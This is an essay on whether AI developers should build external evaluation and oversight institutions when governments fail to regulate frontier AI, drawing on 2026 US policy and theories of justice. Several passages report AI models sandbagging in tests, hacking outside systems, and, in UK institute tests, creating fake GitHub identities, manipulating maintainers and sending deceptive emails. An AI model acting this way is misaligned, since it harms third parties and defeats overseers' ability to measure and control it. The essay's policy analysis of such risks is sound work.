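# Should AI developers build evaluation and oversight institutions when governments do not regulate?

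## What AI developers are being asked to do

The companies that train the most capable AI models also do most of their safety testing. Before a release, employees test the new model on dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a computer network or helping a beginner work with a pathogen. The company then publishes some account of the results, usually called a "system card". Many companies also bring in outside testers, though no US federal law requires them to. The company usually picks these testers, settles the terms in a private contract and has a large say in what the public gets to read.

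If no regulator checks AI companies, one answer is that the companies should build the missing checks themselves. They would pay for outside testers, give them access, and perhaps even set up a body with the standing to judge its founders. This is an odd thing to ask of a firm, but people ask it because the firms have most of what such a body would need. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues observe in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that much of the expertise and data for testing AI models is in the private sector, but that a company testing its own product has a conflict of interest.

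### Terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier model as one whose performance on a broad set of capability tests is no more than a year behind the best. A model can therefore leave the frontier without changing, because newer models have surpassed it. A developer is a company that trains frontier models. The paper also counts a company that substantially extends someone else's model, for instance by training it further. A bank that buys a chatbot for its website is not a developer.

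An evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. In an audit, outsiders with access to non-public information check whether a company's claims are true and whether its practices meet a standard. In the pathogen case, an evaluation might measure how much a model helps a novice troubleshoot laboratory work. An auditor would check whether the company ran that evaluation on the version it released, whether it left out a bad result, and who had the authority to stop the release.

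Even a single evaluation involves developing a test, running it, and interpreting the result. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that these stages overlap, since interpreting a score correctly can take detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. So a company that wrote the test has had some influence on the conclusion, even if someone outside the company ran it.

An oversight institution is a lasting body that sets standards for developers, checks whether they comply, or acts on breaches. A government agency would count and a private organisation could, but a team that a developer hires for three weeks before a launch would not.

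### The four jobs of oversight

Oversight requires setting standards, testing developers against them, publishing the results, and acting when a developer falls short. One body can do all four tasks, or several can share them. In financial auditing, private firms examine the accounts, while public authorities write the rules and step in when an auditor has been negligent.

Brundage and colleagues list three elements: standards, incentives to follow them, and evidence that companies do follow them. The evidence is best split into testing and publishing, because in frontier AI one often happens without the other. In their survey of practice as of December 2025, outside evaluations typically ran under confidential contracts, and system cards sometimes mentioned outside evaluators without naming them or explaining their methods. Most evaluators had only the access that any paying user has. Developers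 therefore largely controlled what happened to the results of outside testing.

Most of what developers have offered so far concerns testing, but the other three jobs matter as much. In an example from Brundage and colleagues, a company with no standard to meet could claim that it "thought about safety before deploying this system", and an auditor could confirm the claim, but nobody would learn anything from it. A failed test also changes nothing unless someone acts on it. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht (2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*) that outside testers can find flaws but cannot by themselves change how companies behave. She would add measurement standards, a channel for reporting failed checks to people outside the company, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

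### Complying, funding, hosting, designing, lobbying

A developer that wants to help has five courses open to it, and it can follow several at once.

- It can comply with rules that others have written. The European Union has a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, under which, as Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, explains, developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" have to give external evaluators free access for testing. A developer that opens its model on those terms is complying.
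- It can fund evaluators. A developer might give a university group a grant to build a test of the group's own devising. Thurnherr and colleagues think that such grants leave room for experimental methods, at some cost in quality control and public accountability.
- It can host them. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI companies give outside teams "employee-like access", so that the teams could check whether a company was keeping its safety commitments.
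- It can design the body that governs the evaluators, as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan to do with a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Stan (2026) describes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*.
- It can press the state to act. OpenAI did this in the same month when it backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives that, on Rubio-Licht's account, would make developers take outside evaluators into their development process.

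These courses of action differ in how much control the developer has over its evaluator. A developer that complies has little. One that funds the evaluator can withdraw the money, one that hosts it can restrict its access, and one that designs it can write the rules and choose the first director. Lobbying leaves the decision to the legislature, at least formally, though a company with good lobbyists may get a law it would have written itself.

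### Permission, obligation and effectiveness

People debating whether AI developers should build oversight bodies tend to conflate three questions: whether a company is permitted to build one, whether it is obliged to, and whether the body would work.

Suppose a mid-sized developer sets up a testing institute at its own expense, gives it full access and promises to abide by its findings, but no other developer joins. Few would deny that the company has the right to do this, since only its own products are tested. It is much less clear that the company has a duty to do it when its rivals avoid the expense. The institute may also do the public little good, because the most dangerous model could easily be one it never tests.

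If the three largest developers founded the institute together and agreed not to release any model that fails its evaluation, the plan would be more likely to work than in the previous case. But it would be harder to establish that they should be allowed to do it. Competition authorities scrutinize agreements between rivals to keep products off the market, and three companies would be deciding for everyone else how much risk is acceptable.

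These questions are related, but answering one does not settle the others. It is hard to see how a company could have a duty to do something it has no right to do, or to make an effort that is certain to be useless. Evidence that self-regulation failed in another industry is a reason to doubt that it would work in AI. Even so, developers might have a duty to do something else, such as support a law.

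### Why anyone wants outsiders

The most familiar reason is conflict of interest. A developer decides whether its own system is too risky to release while also pursuing capability, speed and market share. Brundage and colleagues describe how this can pressure safety staff to narrow a review or sign off early. The decision can go wrong even when everyone is honest, because people in close-knit teams keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away, which psychologists call groupthink.

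There is some evidence that outside evaluators find safety problems. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, found some when they tested models before release, and the developers then dealt with them. Because the developers did not pay these bodies, this is weaker evidence about evaluators who depend on developers' fees.

An outsider who can use only the public product misses a good deal of information. Developers run some systems only inside the company, and they hold back certain details for good reason, such as how they expect somebody might misuse a model to make a chemical weapon. Brundage and colleagues also expect that more capable models will be more likely to underperform deliberately in tests, which would make their outputs a poor guide to what they can do. A serious check therefore needs access to internal records,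 staff and versions of the model that the public never sees. Only the developer can give that access, freely or because a law compels it, so even a government that wanted to do the whole job itself would depend on the company.

The third reason is that competition works against careful companies. Audits take money and time, so if only some developers submit to them, those developers fall behind and the public is still exposed to the unaudited ones. Safety claims are also easy to make. A developer that has taken few precautions can describe them much as a more careful one would, and customers cannot tell the difference. Brundage and colleagues hope that credible audits would fix this, and that passing one would become a selling point, especially with governments and regulated industries. They may eventually be right, but only if buyers care about the difference. Until audits are common, early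 adopters could well be paying for a reputation that wins them few customers.

Outside evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. Thurnherr and colleagues warn that an evaluator that needs repeat business from a developer has a reason to judge it leniently. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of how badly financial auditing can fail when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Evaluators of frontier AI also have only a few large clients available to them. Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that developers should test each other's models before release, which would avoid the dependence on fees, but a company testing a competitor's model has an obvious stake in the result.

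Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision to leaving oversight entirely to government. They argue that governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and to keep up with new kinds of model, and that it is risky to put all the power over AI oversight in one place. Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that could carry out such audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions, so their preference for private auditors calls for some caution. But Brundage and colleagues also argue that governments have to set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones, or the audits will be only for show. The difficulty for a developer is what to do while governments are not providing that supervision.

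In January 2026 Miles Brundage, the paper's lead author, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank, to coincide with the paper's publication. Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, told Kahn that AI companies "kind of write their own rules". AVERI's staff study what standards audits should meet and argue for policies that would move developers towards accepting them. They do not plan to conduct audits themselves. Brundage expects accounting firms, testing companies or start-ups to do that, probably with teams of AI specialists and auditors, since few people know both fields and developers can outbid an auditor for those who do.

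At its launch AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it sought to fund 14 staff for two years. Its donors included the grant-maker Coefficient Giving; the AI Underwriting Company, a specialist insurer that writes its own standards and sees audits as a way to check compliance with them; and current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives. AVERI cannot force developers to do anything. Brundage hoped that large customers, insurers and investors would start to demand audits, and saw regulation or an international agreement as a further possibility.

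By early December 2026, three proposals for a federal regulator of frontier AI were circulating in Congress, but none was law (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The six signatories of a voluntary Joint Commitment with the White House (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) had agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. Stan found no deadline for the auditors to finish their work (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

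## How to tell whether a government has failed to regulate

The US government has not necessarily failed just because Congress has not set up a regulator for frontier AI. Most countries let people climb mountains without a licence. Climbers die every year, but hardly anyone blames the state, because the climbers knew the risk and bore most of it themselves. People would have more reason to blame the state if it let a laboratory keep dangerous viruses in a residential street. The neighbours would not have agreed to the risk and could not inspect the freezers, and only a public authority could make the laboratory let an inspector in.

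A reader who wants to know whether a government has failed can take four steps.

1. Name the job that nobody is doing. "AI is unregulated" is too vague to check, but it is possible to find out whether anyone outside a company has to test its models before release.
2. Look for another public body that does the job. A state legislature, a court or a foreign regulator may cover part of what the national government leaves alone.
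3. Find out why the government is not doing it.
4. If the government decided not to do it, ask whether the people who bear the risk have good reason to accept that decision.

The reason for a gap in regulation affects what a company should do about it. If a law is a year away, a temporary measure may be enough. If the legislature debated a law and rejected it, a company that sets up a substitute regulator for its whole industry is overriding the voters, though it may still have its own models tested. If the company's own lobbyists blocked the law, it should stop that lobbying before it builds anything.

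### Why a government might not regulate

A government may be unable to regulate because it lacks specialists, money, legal powers or access to the models. The best evidence of incapacity is a failed attempt, such as an agency's advertising for testers and being unable to hire any. An official's remark that regulation is too hard is much weaker evidence, because an unwilling government would say the same thing.

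An unwilling government has the means to regulate but does not use them. Its officials may want to avoid a fight with a rich industry, or they may not care much. One sign of unwillingness is that the government does similar work for its own purposes, for example by testing models for military use while telling the public that such tests are impossible.

A government is delaying when it intends to regulate but has not finished doing so. Some delay is reasonable, since drafting a law and consulting people about it take time. One can distinguish delay from refusal by checking whether officials set deadlines and meet them. Delay does more harm in AI than in most industries, because a rule that takes three years to pass will start to apply after the models that prompted it are no longer among the most advanced.

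Capture means that the companies a government ought to regulate steer its decisions to their own benefit. A draft that changes in the direction companies wanted after private contact with them, with no public reason given, suggests capture more strongly than meetings do. Meetings alone do not prove it, because officials have to talk to developers, who have most of the information. Capture can also produce rules, because a large company may welcome a requirement that its smaller rivals cannot afford to meet.

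Finally, a government may consider a risk carefully and decide not to regulate it, which is not necessarily a failure. Regulation costs money, slows down useful products and can protect established companies from competition, and reasonable people weigh these drawbacks differently. In a democracy, voters and their representatives have the right to make choices that a critic thinks are wrong. If every refusal to regulate counted as a failure, any company that disliked a decision could claim the right to override it.

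Still, a considered choice not to regulate can be a failure if it leaves basic rights unprotected. A majority may accept slower trains for everyone, but it has no right to leave some people unprotected against being killed. The choice is also suspect when the harm falls on people who had no vote, such as foreigners, children and people not yet born. And if the companies had test results that legislators never saw, the legislators didn't really weigh the risk, however long they debated.

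These are all matters of degree. Almost every law affects some foreigners, and every legislature acts on incomplete information. A decision should count as a failure only if it exposes people to serious harm or if the missing information could have changed the result.

### The United States up to the summer of 2026

The federal government has imposed duties on AI developers before. In 2023, President Biden's administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies, and Biden issued an executive order that went further. The order required companies to report on their largest training runs and share their safety measures, as Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* recounts. President Trump's administration rescinded it, but the order is still evidence that the government can impose duties on developers, at least ones as simple as reporting.

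In March 2026 the administration published a policy framework that, according to Just Security, aimed to dissuade Congress from overseeing frontier development and to stop the states from doing so. A month later Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model reportedly able to find and exploit security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic chose to give it only to selected organisations so they could fix their systems first. No regulator could have required this or stopped the company from selling the model to everyone.

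The White House then prepared an executive order on frontier models, which Trump was due to sign on 21 May. He put it off, saying he did not like "certain aspects" of it. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, reports that Trump had taken calls from David Sacks, his former AI czar, and other technology industry leaders. Trump signed a new version on 2 June.

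Accounts differ on how much the order changed in those twelve days, which bears on the charge of capture. Mitchell describes the May draft as broader than the signed order, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. The lobbying firm BGR compared the texts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable differences. The signed order added a role for the Secretary of Commerce and, more importantly, cut the maximum time the government could have with a model before the developer released it to other "trusted partners" from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days, so the companies evidently had influence but did not get everything they asked for.

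Under the signed order, officials had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then offer these models to the government for review. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) notes that the order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

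The order also contains the clearest evidence that the absence of binding rules is a deliberate choice. In the opening section of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump says "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". An elected president is entitled to that view, and he stated it in public. But the statement is about regulation in general, and it does not show that anyone compared the burden of, say, a mandatory test for hacking ability with the damage an untested model could do.

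### The unpublished framework

On 4 August, about three days after the 60-day deadline, the administration presented its framework to developers at the White House. That is a short delay for a government, and it suggests that officials can move fast on frontier AI when the president tells them to.

The administration decided not to publish its AI framework. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, pieced together some of the contents from press reports and people who knew about the process. The framework apparently covers closed models (those whose developers do not release the weights for download) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. One of Nolan's sources said that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers may submit a model for up to 30 days, preferably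 in a form close to the one they plan to launch. A mixed group of officials reviews the model, with no single agency in charge.

Under the reported terms, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs during the review, and even the developer's own employees face limits on using it. Those limits would address a gap, since companies often use a new model internally for some time before releasing it. But models with downloadable weights seem to fall outside the framework, including the Chinese models that worry US officials most. Some smaller American companies also fear that customers will prefer closed models because the government appears to have approved them.

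Some secrecy may be justified, because publishing a detailed test of hacking ability could help an attacker, or help a developer train its model to pass. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing which kinds of model the framework covers. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union, which publishes its criteria. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for enforceable federal rules, objected that the framework "doesn't work" if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who would normally be expected to oppose AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors.

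Nolan was told that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. This is stronger evidence of capture than the calls in May, because the large developers learned what the rules were while their smaller competitors and the public did not. It also weakens the claim that Americans have chosen this policy, since they cannot assess rules they are not allowed to read.

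A separate draft order, for a standards body under government supervision, stalled.

### Congress

Congress has neither adopted a system of federal oversight nor decided against one. By the spring, bills on frontier models, such as the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026, had repeatedly stalled in committee. Just Security attributes this to partisanship, disputes over whether federal law should override state law, and fear of losing the AI race to China. In late September, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" an earlier report by the House AI task force, and that consensus was "elusive". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump still opposed legislation.

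The US constitution deliberately makes laws hard to pass, and if a majority cannot agree on a new one, the existing law stands. An impasse is therefore lawful, and one could call it a democratic result, but it is not a considered choice. Legislators who let a bill die in committee over state powers have not decided that frontier models are safe enough without it. Congress seems instead to be delaying, with no date set for a decision. Johnson's remark about the obsolete report shows how delay can lead to more delay, since the technology has changed by the time legislators agree on something.

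### The Joint Commitment

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment, whose formal title is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Several of these companies had recently disclosed that their models had broken into or reached outside systems during tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should have:

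- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure the company deals with them.

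The pact is a sensible list of what a careful company would do, but it has no legal force. Connor Martin used to negotiate agreements with companies for the US Treasury, which by law had to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, he points out that the signatories only "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers. The word "will" appears in only one promise, to meet regularly and establish standards and best practices. Three of the signatories were reportedly already planning the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Martin compares the document to the voluntary commitments of 2023, which were more detailed. He also argues that it doesn't change the companies' incentives, because a developer has no financial reason to move money from capabilities to safety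 while extra spending on capabilities brings a better return.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos were at the lunch where the others agreed to the text. *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) collects reports that Zuckerberg came up with the idea after talking to Johnson at a state dinner, then circulated a draft. Two of Politico's sources said Huang and administration officials helped shape it.

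A chief executive drafting the government's safety policy for his own company is perhaps the most direct form of industry influence. But there is nothing wrong with companies writing a pledge about their own conduct, so the charge of capture depends on whether the government then treats the pledge as a replacement for law.

The people involved disagreed about this. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) contrasts Amodei, who told reporters that the document was only "a start", with Sacks, who presented it as a success for Trump and wrote that companies were "accepting responsibility". Zuckerberg also called it a start. The text allows both readings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) quotes a line in which the signatories accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify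 these steps" in law. The lack of a law is a delay if the administration acts on that line, but a choice if Sacks is right. That choice has defenders outside the government. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the document in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but acknowledges that it leaves other questions unanswered.

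Trump called the Joint Commitment "morally binding" and defended relying on self-policing to reporters by saying it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models". But federal employees in his own administration were already testing frontier models before release, which contradicts his argument that the government lacks the capacity.

### Task force and deadlines

Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to deal with AI. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) names the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission as its heads. Gold (2026) reports in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* that its first "action" followed an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications. By mid-October the task force had a charter and a 120-day clock,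 and it had told developers to report incidents. Stan (2026) quotes the warning "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

On 3 December the task force and the six signatories agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to have formed an internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a roadmap for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House says only that each company "will aim to" convene the board committee by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report that still describes the underlying agreement as "nonbinding".

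The dates are an improvement because anyone can now see whether a company has missed one. But the auditors are due a month before the companies must have any standards, and those standards are internal, so a company could set itself an easy one and pass. The White House also didn't announce a penalty for a company that doesn't hire an auditor.

### What kind of failure this is

A lack of capacity explains little of this record. The federal government may well be short of specialists, but it has tested models, written a framework in two months and got six powerful companies to agree on dates. Unwillingness fits the president's position better, since he has had several chances to make part of the system compulsory and has declined each time. The problem in Congress is deadlock. The evidence of capture is suggestive, but an administration that already disliked regulation might have done much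 the same without any calls from the industry.

Defenders of the policy can say that voters elected a president who prefers innovation to regulation, and that other laws still apply. Trump said the Justice Department and the FBI would catch people who misuse AI. People can also sue developers, and Duball describes a class action against OpenAI over its models' hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anyone who thinks prosecution and damages are enough to keep developers careful can reasonably deny that the state has failed.

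That defence is weakest for harms that no court can repair afterwards, such as an attack on hospitals or a power grid. It also does not address the information problem. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Neither voters nor legislators could have taken those warnings into account. Models that break into computers over the internet can also harm people in any country, most of whom cannot vote in American elections. So the federal government has probably failed, mainly because it left people exposed to serious risks that it had no reliable way of knowing about. How much remains to be done depends on what other public bodies are doing.

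### What public bodies already do

The main federal testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under Biden as the AI Safety Institute and was renamed under Trump. It kept testing models, though many had expected it to drop safety in favor of promoting AI, and it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. The agreements allow CAISI to evaluate models before and after release.

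The agreements are voluntary, and they cover a different set of companies from the Joint Commitment. Microsoft agreed to testing but did not sign the Joint Commitment, while Meta and Nvidia signed it but are not among the five companies in CAISI's announcement. Amazon is in neither group. CAISI's own position is not very secure either, as one director reportedly lost the job after four days.

Two states have gone further than the federal government. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which Just Security dates to March 2026, takes effect in January 2027. Both laws are enforceable and require developers to disclose what their frontier models can do, but neither lets a regulator halt a release or obliges a company to reduce a risk. SB 53 covers catastrophes that cause 50 deaths or more than a billion dollars in damage, but a developer that foresees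 one only has to report what it is doing about it.

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on providers of general-purpose models, including American ones. They must document what their models can do and take steps against "systemic risks", which include serious harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Enforcement was due to begin in August 2026. The accompanying code of practice, which calls for free access for external evaluators, is not binding. Just Security's main criticism is that neither the Act nor the code specifies how far a company must reduce a risk or how to measure the reduction, which leaves developers to decide when they have done enough.

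The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Nolan reports that during its cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, two models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models created fake identities on the software platform GitHub, tried to manipulate people who maintain software there, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given them internet access and turned off important safeguards. It is now building network controls and real-time monitoring, and it deserves credit for making the incident public. The incident also shows that a public tester can put outsiders at risk and needs oversight itself.

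The table sorts this work by the four jobs of oversight, as of early December 2026. It leaves out general criminal and civil law, which applies everywhere once somebody has suffered harm.

| Job | US federal government | California | New York | European Union | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Setting standards | Voluntary: each company writes its own by 31 January 2027 | Not done: no required level of safety | Not done: no required level of safety | By law, but with no stated level of safety | Not done by law |
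| Testing | Voluntary: CAISI's agreements and the 30-day review | Not done by the state | Not done by the state | Partly by law: developers document capabilities; outside testing falls under the non-binding code | Voluntary: AI Security Institute |
| Publishing results | Voluntary: developers mostly decide what to release | By law since January 2026 | By law from January 2027 | Partly by law: a duty to document, which is less than a duty to publish | Voluntary: the institute releases some findings |
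| Acting on breaches | Not done: no penalty under the Joint Commitment | By law for failure to disclose; no power to stop a release | The same, from January 2027 | By law, with enforcement due from August 2026 | Not done by law |

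## Who must create institutions and who need only comply with them

If the US government leaves gaps in the oversight of frontier AI, AI companies are not automatically obliged to fill them. Normally a company does its part by obeying the law. A restaurant owner, for example, has to pass the health inspection but isn't expected to set up the health department. It is harder to say what she owes her customers in a town that has no health department, and political philosophers have worked on versions of that question for about fifty years.

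### Primary and secondary agents of justice

Writers on global justice tend to describe the rights everyone should enjoy and say much less about who has to secure them. Onora O'Neill, a British philosopher, tries to correct this in *Agents of Justice* (2001). She thinks a list of rights achieves little until somebody in particular has the matching obligations. Williams, in *Ranking Agents of Justice* (2018), quotes her as saying that these obligations must go to "specific, identifiable agents and agencies" able to carry them out.

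She then distinguishes primary from secondary agents of justice. A primary agent can decide how to build principles of justice into institutions in some domain. A secondary agent contributes to justice mainly by meeting the demands that primary agents make. Take the principle that nobody should sell medicines that poison people. A state acts as a primary agent when it sets up a licensing agency and decides what counts as proof that a drug is safe. A drug company that runs the required trials acts as a secondary agent.

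Most writers assume that the primary agents are states. A state can make rules for everyone in its territory, coordinate millions of people, and punish those who refuse to comply. On Williams's account, O'Neill thinks that states often do the job badly, but that they are the best primary agents available and are necessary for justice.

This division of labour only works if the state is just and strong. If the state is unjust, a company that does everything it asks may be helping to commit an injustice. If the state is weak, it asks for little or cannot enforce what it asks, so a company can comply fully and contribute almost nothing. O'Neill concentrates on weak states, which other writers had discussed less, and examines what other agents there can do. For example, a mining company in a country with few labour inspectors may employ the only engineers who know how to make a mine safe.

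In a passage that Williams quotes, O'Neill describes companies as "economically and socially complex institutions" with several aims, in reply to the objection that they exist to make money and therefore cannot be agents of justice. She says they can use their power to support greater justice, greater injustice or the status quo. The distinction between primary and secondary agents is then less clear in a weak state. The mining company may have to decide matters that a working state would have decided for it, such as how long a miner may stay underground.

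O'Neill concludes that companies in weak states can contribute to justice by doing more than they are told, and that theories of justice should recognise this. She does not conclude that a company becomes a government, that every company able to build an institution must build it, or that companies may take over from a capable state whose policy they dislike. Williams attributes a stronger argument to O'Neill and others, in which a company that has the capacity to advance justice in a weak state has a responsibility to do so. But capacity is in the first place a condition for having any obligation, since it makes no sense to demand the impossible. The argument needs a further premise to show that a company able to advance justice must do so.

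Being a primary agent also takes more than power. Dryzek and Tanasoca (2021), in a chapter also called *Agents of Justice*, argue that O'Neill's account is incomplete because it overlooks how hard it is to apply an abstract principle in practice. They call the agents who do this work "formative agents of justice". Nearly everyone agrees that an AI company should not expose strangers to unreasonable risk, but somebody has to decide whether a model that makes a novice slightly more likely to finish a dangerous experiment is an unreasonable risk. A developer that files the reports California requires leaves such decisions to others, while the founders of a standards body would be making them.

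### The duty to help establish what is missing

The best-known candidate for the further premise comes from John Rawls, the American philosopher whose *A Theory of Justice* appeared in 1971. Rawls calls some duties "natural" because people have them whatever they have signed, promised or joined. The duty not to be cruel is one example. Another is the natural duty of justice, which he introduces in section 19 and defends in section 51. It has two parts:

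- People must comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them, and do their share in them.
- Where just institutions do not exist, people must help to establish them, provided that this does not cost them too much.

Rawls is not quite consistent about the limit on cost. In section 19 he asks for help "without too much cost to ourselves", but in section 51 he writes "with little cost", which would excuse people much sooner. Neither wording gives an amount, and the difference could be large for a company that has to delay a profitable product.

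Complying with an institution is usually a definite task, because the law specifies what to file and when. The duty to help establish one is much vaguer, because a developer that accepts it still does not know which institution to support or whom to join. Belic, in a doctoral thesis on global institutions, asks whether such a duty is too indeterminate to mean much when no authority coordinates the work. She doubts that an authority is always necessary, and looks at how conventions could coordinate it instead. A convention is a pattern that people follow because others follow it, like driving on the right. If several developers gave outside testers the same kind of access, a newcomer would know what to offer even though nobody had ordered it.

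Rawls wrote about persons, which raises the question of whether a company can have the natural duty of justice. The political philosopher Laura Valentini thinks it can. In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, she counts corporations as moral agents, along with states, churches and universities, because they have procedures for weighing moral reasons and acting on the result. Some philosophers deny that an organisation can be a moral agent. Even if they are right, the executives and directors of an AI company are persons, and the duty would bind them when they decide what the company does.

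### What Valentini thinks the duty demands

Many philosophers use the natural duty of justice to infer, from what states owe, what everyone else should do when states fail. Valentini thinks the duty supports this inference less than they suppose. She discusses socioeconomic justice, such as lifting people out of poverty, and starts from the claim that its demands apply first to institutions, because no individual can control what enough other people do. Individuals therefore have a duty to comply with just institutions, reform unjust ones and build those that are missing.

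So justice may require something other than a direct remedy. If taxes on the rich are too low, Valentini thinks that justice requires a rich person to campaign for a better law, but not to give money to a poor person while the law stays as it is.

Each person owes a fair share of this work. Valentini asks what happens if some people do nothing. Suppose 30% of a university's staff ignore a reform that would stop students from losing classes when a lecturer is away, and the other 70% could push it through with some extra effort. It would be good of them to do so. But the students' complaint is against the university and the 30%, and the students have no right to demand more from staff who have already done their part, unless those staff accepted jobs that included covering for colleagues. In general, Valentini thinks people owe others more than a fair share as a matter of justice only if a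 contract or role requires it.

She thinks the 70% may still have a duty of beneficence, the general duty to help people in need when the burden is reasonable. The kind of duty determines whether the person in need can demand help or only ask for it. If Carl depends on meals he has bought from Jenny's delivery company, he can demand them. If Jenny instead meets Carl as a hungry stranger on her travels, she may act wrongly by walking past, but he can only ask for help and should be grateful if she gives it.

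Valentini argues that people have no duty of justice to support a reform that is certain to fail because nearly everyone else shirks, a conclusion she admits is unpalatable. In her example, a shopkeeper named John need not put off refurbishing his shop and waste his money on such a reform. The same reasoning applies to picnickers who could free two people from a cave by moving a boulder together. If none of them is willing to help, no single picnicker breaks a duty by failing to push alone. Valentini still considers them bad people, but she holds nobody in particular responsible for the injuries that follow.

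She allows this excuse only when the effort is clearly pointless, not when its success is merely in doubt. In other cases, she says, people should signal that they are willing to do their part, or everyone will wait for everyone else. She adds that someone who helped cause the injustice may have to act even without hope of success, if that is the most credible way to express regret, and that a person who saves money because justice demands nothing of them may owe more to charity.

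An AI developer would find it hard to use John's excuse. John is one of tens of millions of citizens, while only six companies signed the Joint Commitment. If a single large developer opened its models to outside testers, the others would have to explain why they had not. A developer could also easily show its willingness by publishing the terms on which it would join a common testing scheme if its competitors joined too. Valentini herself allows for this kind of difference when she says that the suspicion of futility does not apply to actors as influential as China or the United States.

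### Acting rightly and getting others to do so

In *Two Kinds of Climate Justice* (2014), the political philosopher Simon Caney distinguishes two kinds of responsibility. A first-order duty is a duty to act or refrain from acting, such as cutting one's own emissions. A second-order duty is a duty to get other agents to meet their first-order duties, whether by enforcing a rule, giving them incentives to comply, or removing obstacles. Caney assigns second-order duties mainly to those with the power to influence others.

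Williams reports that Caney uses the terms somewhat differently in another work, where a second-order duty-bearer is a back-up who does the job when the agent who should have done it fails. The difference is important for AI companies. If a government ought to test frontier models and doesn't, a back-up would set up a testing institute, while an agent with a second-order duty in the climate sense would try to get the government to test them.

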